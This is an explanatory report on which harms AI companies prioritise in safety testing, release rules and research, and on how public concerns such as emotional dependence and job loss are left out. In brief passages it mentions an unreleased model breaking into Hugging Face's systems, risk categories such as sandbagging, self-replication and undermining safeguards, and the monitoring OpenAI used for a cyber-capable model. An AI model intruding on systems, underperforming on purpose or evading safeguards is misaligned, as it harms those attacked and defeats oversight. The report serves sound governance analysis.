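# Whose concerns set the agenda in AI safety, and whose are left out

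## Background: what a safety agenda is and how the public is consulted

The safety agenda of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is the set of harms that the company studies, tests for, or treats as a reason to stop a release. Company staff write most of it, with advice from experts they choose. Governments, universities and charities have compiled their own lists by asking members of the public what worries them about AI, through surveys, panels and citizens' assemblies. These lists need not match the companies' agendas. Company staff know the technology and answer to an employer, while the people consulted live with the products and few of them know what happens inside the laboratory.

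Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which can converse, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Seven of these companies published safety policies just before the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

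Alignment teams in these companies try to make a model pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Safety teams have the wider job of looking for ways a model could do damage and building protections. Much of the work is evaluations, or repeatable tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, shows the range. OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with attacks, compared its behavior with its predecessor's on more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks, and checked how it answers teenagers who ask about self-harm.

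Writers on AI safety often use "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, define a risk as the potential for a bad outcome, considered with its likelihood and severity, and a harm as the bad outcome itself. For example, someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot and confides in it instead of friends risks losing those friends, and the loss would be a harm. Overreliance is a broader term for depending on an AI system more than its reliability warrants, or so much that one's own skills decline. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of real conversations with companion chatbots, found emotional dependence alongside harm to relationships 25 times, the third-highest count among the patterns it tracked. One participant told the chatbot that "it feels like I have no one else". These counts don't show whether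 the dependence caused the loneliness or the loneliness came first.

### Three levels of an agenda, and three kinds of neglect

Research is the easiest level of an agenda to reach, and its findings do not oblige anyone to change a product. OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being grew out of a more humanlike voice feature that the company demonstrated in May 2024. Outside testers thanked this version more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. That autumn, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI also ran a four-week randomised experiment, which *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises. The mode of interaction (text, a neutral voice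 or an engaging one) and the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence. People who trusted the chatbot more at the outset, or felt more drawn to it, tended to become more dependent.

Testing is a stronger commitment because the company measures the harm again with each new model. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance, its term for this kind of dependence, to its standard baseline safety tests. Staff had mapped the types of harm, measured them in evaluations and real conversations, asked outside clinicians to review the definitions, retrained the model and measured again. They estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The test checks whether the model produces content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional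 dependence disallow. Automated graders judged the updated GPT-5 model 97% compliant on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version.

That is a large improvement in the chatbot's replies, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to the user. A lonely person could receive flawless replies for six hours a day and still withdraw from everyone else.

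Far fewer concerns can stop a model's release. Companies list these in frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for testing their strongest models for dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches "High" capability in any of them, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

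Emotional dependence is not among the three areas, and severity is only one of five criteria that a new area would have to meet. OpenAI says it sets this high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. Emotional reliance was one of six categories in OpenAI's tests of Astra for users under 18, and the model scored better than its predecessor. When Astra's cyber capability reached the framework's "Critical" level, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use inside the company, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. A very poor score on emotional reliance might also delay a launch in practice, since OpenAI writes of a "safety bar" for model behaviour, but the framework's explicit duty to withhold a model applies to the dangerous capabilities.

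An organisation can therefore neglect a risk in three ways. It may not know about the risk, it may know but have no measure of it, or it may measure the risk but give it little money or no weight in release decisions. By 2022, academic studies reviewed in *The User-In-Context Framework* had described how distressed and isolated people formed attachments to Replika, a companion chatbot. OpenAI's first study of emotional dependence came two years later and its routine test a year after that, so the risk now mainly lacks weight in the company's release decisions. The remedy depends on the kind of neglect. An assembly of citizens can tell a company something it did not know, but it can do much less about a harm that the company already measures and has decided to rank low.

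Emotional dependence may be correctly ranked low. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The same paper cites a survey of students in which 90% of companion users were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, and suggests that the chatbot may be a lifeline for some of them. Three weeks of assigned use is weak evidence about the small minority who become most attached, but anyone who wants emotional dependence to rank higher has to address these findings.

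### Power over the agenda, and undone science

Political scientists named this sort of influence in the 1960s. Scholars of American city politics in the 1950s and 1960s studied power by watching who won when officials made decisions, which left out issues that never came up for a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method misses half of the subject. They wrote, in a passage quoted by the online course provider FutureLearn, that a group also has power when it "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts". *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called the practice nondecision-making, which meant limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures.

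Two further points in the 1963 article bear on public consultation. First, the threat of sanctions separates power from influence, so a panel whose advice a company can ignore without penalty has influence at best. The second is the rule of anticipated reactions, a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see most of them passed, but may have no power over Congress at all. Similarly, a high rate of accepted recommendations is weak evidence of public power if the organisers of a consultation ask only questions that are likely to produce acceptable recommendations.

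It is hard to observe a decision that nobody made. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, granted that the idea of nondecisions points to areas researchers may have overlooked, but found it too confused to serve as an analytic tool and thought that the ordinary study of decisions could do the same work. For AI companies, Debnam is at least partly right. A published threshold for severe harm is a decision with a date and a stated reason, and researchers can examine it like any other. The concept of nondecisions is useful where no document exists, but researchers should be slow to infer from an issue's absence alone that somebody suppressed it.

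Sociologists of science have studied a related problem. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that social movements or civil society groups consider worthwhile but that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored. They attribute this neglect mostly to money. Research is expensive and elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, so knowledge tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They stress that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree, and some projects cost little. In Louisiana, for example, residents near industrial plants sampled the air with cheap devices and used the results to challenge official assurances that it was safe.

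Their longest example concerns chlorine. Around the Great Lakes, regulators and the chemical industry assessed chlorinated substances one at a time and restricted those proven harmful. Environmental campaigners wanted to presume the whole class dangerous and put the burden of proof on manufacturers. They argued that testing each substance was impossible, since there were tens of thousands or more, and that calls for more testing only helped preserve a failing system. The rule about what counted as proof shaped the research agenda as much as any budget did. Similarly, AI release rules that cover only what a single model can do could keep emotional dependence, which builds up over months of use, off the research agenda.

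Frickel and colleagues describe affected people disagreeing about what research they want. Some breast cancer activists pressed for research on environmental causes, while most advocates backed the priorities of mainstream cancer science. Movements also ask for less research of some kinds, as animal rights groups do. Hess's later book, also titled *Undone Science*, applies that concept to activists and entrepreneurs who try to change whole industries.

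### Ways of asking the public

Structured public input means any organised process that recruits people, asks them questions and reports the answers. The forms differ so much that a claim about what "the public wants" is hard to interpret without knowing which form produced it. In the table below, the figures for deliberative polls, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are averages from Česnulaitytė's chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Models of representative deliberative processes*. They cover face-to-face processes that public authorities commissioned, up to 2020, and the average for assemblies is based on only six cases. The other rows give typical arrangements.

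| Form | Usual size | Who takes part | Time per person | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | 1,000 or more | A sample meant to resemble the population | Minutes | Percentages for each answer |
| Wiki survey | Hundreds or thousands | Often anyone who visits the website | Minutes, or as long as they like | Ranked ideas, some of them from participants |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | People drawn by lottery | 1.6 days | Opinions, and how they changed |
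| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | People drawn by lottery | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | People drawn by lottery | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Workshop | Dozens | People the organisers invite | A day or more | A report or research agenda |
| Stakeholder consultation | No fixed size | Interested parties who choose to reply | Hours, to write a response | Submissions and a summary |

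A citizens' assembly is a group of people drawn by lottery to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers use the name loosely, and Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "assemblies" as juries or panels because of their design. A stakeholder assembly is different again. The one described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public for one day in 2026. Its main recommendation to the British government was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The university also cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

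Ordinary surveys are poorly suited to finding neglected risks because respondents can only choose from the options listed. In the *Wiki surveys* chapter of *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik describes a 1979 experiment on what people most want in a job. When people answered in their own words, nearly 60% of the answers fell outside the researchers' five listed options. In a wiki survey, which Salganik developed with Karen Levy, participants choose between pairs of statements and can add their own for others to judge. New York's Mayor's Office started one with 25 ideas for a greener city. The 1,436 participants contributed 464 more, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas were theirs. City staff still approved each new idea before it entered the pool, so even this format leaves its organisers some of the power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

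### Ethics, safety and the Bletchley summit

The argument over whose concerns should count has largely followed a division between two research communities. People who use the term "AI ethics" work mainly on harms from existing systems, such as discrimination by models trained on biased data or the spread of false stories about real people. People who use the term "AI safety" have worked mainly on what more capable systems might do, such as help someone build a weapon or escape human control. The labels are loose, and some researchers work on both kinds of problem.

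The ethics camp starts with people AI has already harmed, who can be identified and counted and who often belong to groups with little say over the technology. On this view, talk of future catastrophe diverts money and official attention from these people. It also suits companies, which would rather discuss the immense power of their next product than the defects of the current one. The ethics camp also does not concede that its problems are smaller than those of a future catastrophe. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that AI's wider effects on society may themselves threaten democracy, human rights and equality.

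Safety researchers reply that some harms could kill thousands the first time they occur, so requiring victims before acting is the wrong standard of proof. OpenAI makes the same point in a note in its framework, which says that much can be learned about existing risks from experience with past products, but that new risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never occurred. In 2023 this was largely an argument about the future. It is less so now that OpenAI has released a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

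The Bletchley summit made the quarrel public because the British government had to decide which risks a summit on "AI safety" would cover and who should attend. It chose frontier AI and brought together about 150 representatives. According to the government's summary, they found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but disagreed about which risks should come first. Many wanted present harms tackled with the same energy, and the summary noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. One kind of risk plainly does not rule out the other, but testing staff and ministers' time are limited, and the summit helped to direct both. Participating governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before release, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute whose remit ran from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

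Critics disputed the framing as the summit approached. More than 1,800 people signed a letter from Mozilla and Columbia University arguing that openness in AI was "an antidote not a poison". François and colleagues took up the theme a year later and found too few ways for the communities that AI harms most to take part in safety work. The summit's guests were ministers and leaders from industry, universities and civil society. The People's Panel on AI, a small group from the public, followed that week's debates from outside the summit.

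## How companies decide which harms to test for before release

Of the frameworks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit test for adding a new risk. The current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still has chapters on the same three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

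### From a concern to a release rule

OpenAI first puts a proposed risk through what it calls a holistic risk assessment. Staff draw on the company's own research and, where they think it appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They also consider what laws and official policies require. Users and the wider public are not among these sources, so their concerns would have to reach the assessment through a researcher, an official or a new law.

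OpenAI applies five criteria, based partly on a framework from Meta. A risk that meets all five becomes a Tracked Category, the only kind with thresholds that can hold up a release.

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
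- Severe: at least one plausible scenario in the area would reach that scale.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

For each tracked category, staff write a threat model, an account of how a person or the AI itself could cause the harm, and set capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known threat. The tests cover the process of making a weapon from the first idea to its release, including troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask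 for deeper study or conclude that the model has crossed a threshold. A second report must then match each route to harm with safeguards and evidence that they work.

A risk that fails OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category can still become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies further and reviews periodically, if it might contribute to severe harm. The five current examples are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, an AI's ability to copy itself and survive, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, but it gives the research priority because the harm would be so large. A risk that is hard to measure can therefore still become a Research Category. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in the same revision and did not make it a Research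 Category.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and makes the final decision on each release, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who decide whether to release a model also decide which risks can delay it. According to a *Financial Times* report covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

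### Five concerns and five criteria

The table below applies the criteria to five concerns. OpenAI tracks the first two. The verdicts on the other three, and the reasons for all five, are interpretations of the criteria's wording, not decisions by OpenAI.

| Concern | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a novice making a biological weapon | Pass | Pass: tests of laboratory advice | Pass | Pass: novices had no such help in 2021 | Pass: nobody can recall a pathogen |
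| Automated cyberattack | Pass | Pass: tests of finding and exploiting flaws | Pass: mainly economic damage | Pass: such attacks needed skilled people | Pass |
| Mass job loss | Pass | Doubtful: tests show what a model can do, not whom employers dismiss | Pass, if lost wages count as damage | Doubtful: older automation also cost jobs, though perhaps more slowly | Fail: gradual, and governments have remedies |
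| Overreliance | Doubtful: few clear routes to mass casualties | Fail: depends on users' habits | Doubtful | Doubtful: people trusted older software too much as well | Fail: most people can relearn a skill |
| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Doubtful: a route exists through suicide, of unknown size | Doubtful: tests cover replies, not months of use | Doubtful | Doubtful: users grew attached to older chatbots | Fail for most harms, though a death is irreversible |

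Mass job loss comes closest to meeting all the criteria. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total of $200 billion a year would be large enough for OpenAI's definition. The economy as a whole would arguably lose less, because some of this money would reappear as profits or lower prices. Job loss is more likely to fail the last criterion, since layoffs would probably spread over years and governments can offer retraining and benefits. Someone who doubts that these remedies would work for millions of people at once could reasonably conclude that it meets this criterion too.

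For companion chatbots, severity depends on adding up small harms across many users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. If dependence gravely injured one in fifty of them, that would be 3,000 people. Nobody has shown a rate anywhere near one in fifty, and finding the actual rate would take long studies of users.

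OpenAI's own choices suggest that the criteria leave considerable room for judgement. The company tracks AI that speeds up AI research because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to follow and "potentially irremediable". The harm is indirect, since new dangers might appear faster than people could find and contain them. This worry is reasonable, and it may be a special case because such an acceleration could weaken the safeguards against every other harm. But "potentially irremediable" is a looser standard than the criterion itself, and mass job loss might also meet it.

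### What Google, Anthropic and the law add

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, without a comparable checklist. They then define a Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds a lower tier for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. This tier currently covers weapons, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Google also has a critical level for harmful manipulation, but treats it as misuse, in which somebody exploits a manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. That description poorly fits a companion app whose ordinary users gradually become dependent on it.

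The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic does not set a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage for a risk to count as catastrophic, but its examples, threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, suggest a higher bar than OpenAI's.

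Anthropic also changed what its thresholds commit it to in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, it promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are ambitious but not hard commitments. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

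Laws in California and the European Union have produced another list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's account of how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which covers "catastrophic" risks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers "systemic" risks. OpenAI calls both kinds "systemic", and its definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

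The table below compares the four documents.

| Risk | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered | Critical level | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Covered, with threat models still in development | Critical level | No threshold |
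| Cyberattack | Tracked | Covered | Critical level | No threshold of its own |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Covered under loss of control | Critical level | Threshold |
| Misaligned or uncontrollable AI | Research only | Covered, mostly with exploratory tiers | Lower tier | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered, with no settled tiers | Critical level | No threshold |
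| Job loss, overreliance, companion dependence | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The legal definition's threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than the thousands in the *Preparedness Framework*, which should help it cover neglected risks. But it requires the harm to come from "a single incident", a restriction the framework doesn't have, and this makes it harder to count harms that build up across many users. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 people would count, but 60 suicides over a year, each after months of conversation with the same chatbot, might not. Lost wages would also be hard to describe as property damage.

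Including a harm on the legal list does not guarantee that companies will test for it before release. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address the risk better than evaluations beforehand. This is sensible for election interference, where much depends on who is using the model and how many fake accounts they run. But it also means that the public is exposed to the model before the main safeguard starts to work.

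The companies' lists of harms overlap heavily, most of all on biological weapons and AI research, but the companies also read one another's work. OpenAI credits Meta for its criteria, Anthropic for the format of some of its reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for first proposing policies of this kind. Google cites documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading companies set up to work on safety together. Borrowing helps the companies test for the same things, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence of expert consensus than if each had reached its list independently.

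### What happened when a listed risk appeared

OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure that the model was dangerous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a goal. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted as an agent.

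These measures used a lot of computing power and delayed training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. If an automated monitor found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also stopped one important kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

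The framework was not the only reason for the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to a recent incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. After further training, Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra publicly on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

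OpenAI worked out part of this response as it went along. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it eleven days after the first warning about Astra. Meanwhile, OpenAI had continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Even so, the company changed what it was doing within days because the risk was on its list.

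On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The timing alone does not show that the threshold decision led to the pause.

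Both companies treated uncertainty about a listed risk as a reason for caution. OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, and Anthropic acted on a forecast. Uncertainty about a risk that is not yet listed has the opposite effect, because OpenAI's criteria for listing a risk require a known causal path and a test that tracks it. In the dispute over chlorine, campaigners and manufacturers similarly disagreed about who had to prove what.

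### Is the short list justified?

The main argument for a short list is that companies can correct some mistakes after a release and not others. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 when its replies to emotionally dependent users proved inadequate, but retraining a model would not stop an epidemic it had helped to cause. It therefore makes sense to reserve the strongest rule, a duty to withhold the model, for cases where a later correction would be useless. A list with fifty entries might also leave senior staff with little time for the few that could kill thousands of people.

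The companies add that other teams handle other harms, which is true but not a full answer. Besides the tests for users under 18, OpenAI's system card for Astra covers simulated conversations about mental health. Google has a wider set of responsibility practices, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The frontier frameworks alone are therefore not fair evidence that these companies ignore everyday harms.

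However, these other tests may have less influence on a release than a threshold would. When OpenAI summarised Astra's results in higher-risk conversations and with users under 18, it compared the model with its predecessor. A model can be better than the last one and still do a lot of damage. If the company set a threshold in advance, outsiders would know how bad a result has to be before it delays a release.

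A slow harm can meet the criteria if it is also irremediable, although critics sometimes argue that no slow harm can. But evidence of permanent damage usually arrives late. If junior doctors rely on AI for diagnosis and never learn to do it themselves, their hospital may discover this only after the older doctors have retired, and no test of the model before its release would have measured it. The requirements that a capability be measurable and that its harm be immediate or irremediable are each defensible, but together they exclude most harms of this kind.

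People who worry mainly about catastrophe have also objected to the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi complained that the 2025 revision downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and said that other companies shared some of OpenAI's faults. The dispute over what to leave out is therefore not simply between the ethics and safety camps.

The defence is most convincing for companion chatbots, because a company can measure and change how its own product talks to lonely people. It is weaker for overreliance, which may leave few traces in any one conversation. It is weakest for mass job loss, which could exceed OpenAI's figure for economic damage and which no update to a chatbot would reverse. OpenAI could reply that elected governments should decide how to weigh jobs against cheaper goods and services, and that a company that withheld a model to protect employment would be making economic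 policy for everyone. That is a good reason to let governments decide, but they would still need someone to measure the risk before the model is released.

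## What company researchers study, and what the wider field worries about

Research puts fewer obligations on a company than a release rule does, so slow or hard-to-measure harms should be more likely to get attention in research. Judging by what the largest companies publish, few of them get much attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities.

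Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", then used a language model to discard papers that contained these words but were not about safety or reliability. A language model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. The researchers divided credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

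### Alignment and testing come first

The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of the testing concerned models before release. By a rough estimate, only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt in any depth with what happens after release. Academics had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. But safety as a whole made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. Other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI far more than that of any of the six universities, so these companies' choice of topics probably influences what everyone else studies.

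Strauss and colleagues then searched by keyword for papers on topics where a deployed product could do serious damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers. About 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Because these percentages include papers that aren't about safety, they don't show how much safety research covers such topics. Only 26% of the matching medical papers and 18% of the matching finance papers were about safety.

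Within this small group, the universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. The universities had 16 papers on behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion, and the companies had 6. None of these papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. The keywords may partly explain this, since they included "addictive" but not "dependence" or "attachment".

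*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an older count from within the same period, looked more closely at three of the companies. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on better ways of using human feedback in training, and 24% were on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. It found none on the risks of several AI systems interacting or on how to control a model that might be misaligned. The count included only research on large-scale misuse and accidents, so it gives little information about everyday harms.

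In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers, and in 2025 it overtook ethics research. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned a harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Part of that difference arises because Silva classified most work on social bias as ethics.

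*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) looked for research on harms that the companies' release rules leave out. It found 10 papers on threats to users' thinking or mental health among about 18,000 at the main machine learning and language processing conferences in 2025. Two were about addiction and none about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine. The same conferences had far more work on discrimination and false information. The companies' technical reports for seven families of models from 2022 to 2025 also had little on addiction or deskilling, although OpenAI began routinely testing for emotional reliance near the end of that period.

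The published literature looks broader from an engineering perspective. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted, and the next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring. They concluded that AI safety extends the older practice of making aircraft, medicines and software reliable, and that nobody should have to believe in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) to work on it. Their search terms favoured this result because the terms included "robust" and covered machine learning in general. The review also excluded papers tied to one narrow application, which would have removed some work on harms in particular settings.

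### What the counts miss

Silva found a single conference paper on biological risk in six years, yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all test their models for it. Papers therefore don't reliably show everything a company works on. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for leaving safety work unpublished: publishing may help competitors or teach attackers how to get around a safeguard, or nobody may want to write the paper.

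Product safety is especially easy to miss. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests, so they would not have counted a test for emotional reliance that appeared only there. They found just four papers on moderating or filtering chatbot output, although companies do this every day.

The results can also depend on which websites a count includes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort research by title, and the share of safety work in Anthropic's output appeared to be falling, but the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety findings. None of these counts measures money or staff time, so a weekend's experiment can count as much as a year-long project by thirty people.

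The evidence is therefore good for judging which research companies share, but weak for judging all the research they do. Publication still matters for neglected harms, because outsiders can't check a private study of how a chatbot affects lonely users, and other companies can't learn from it.

### Why some harms get less research

Commercial incentives are the most obvious explanation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to investigate, and less to publicise, anything that could put customers off. Their figures offer some support. Companies produced nearly as many papers as universities (24 to 28) on accuracy, which includes false answers and coding errors. Customers notice these faults and may stop paying because of them. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had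 two reasons to develop it. They have no such commercial reason to do research that leads people to use chatbots less.

Liability may discourage the same research. A company that discovers its chatbot is addictive has produced evidence that could be used to sue it, and its internal records may also reveal bias or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that share such data, comparing it to the rules under which American banks report suspicious transactions. The law can also encourage research. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies prioritize discrimination and illegal content partly because regulations already cover them.

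The privacy of company data explains the gaps in university research better than the gaps in the companies' own. A company can study dependence on its chatbot because it can see how often people return and what they say to it over several months, but it may not want to. Outside researchers may want to study dependence but be unable to, because they mostly rely on incidents that reach the press and on old or limited collections of conversations.

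Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A researcher can usually recognise instructions for making a weapon in a single reply, whereas dependence builds up over months. Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated measurements and about 1% studied people. Academics who need to publish regularly will also prefer problems with ready-made datasets. The companies' criteria for release rules favour measurable risks too, so harms that are hard to measure get less attention in both research and release rules.

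Funders and a close-knit research community may have influenced which problems seemed important. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which stresses the distant future) and the study of existential risk. The paper examines online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, get a job at an AI company and then read the forums for ideas about what to work on. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into this community. The fund collapsed with his exchange later that year, but the community survived.

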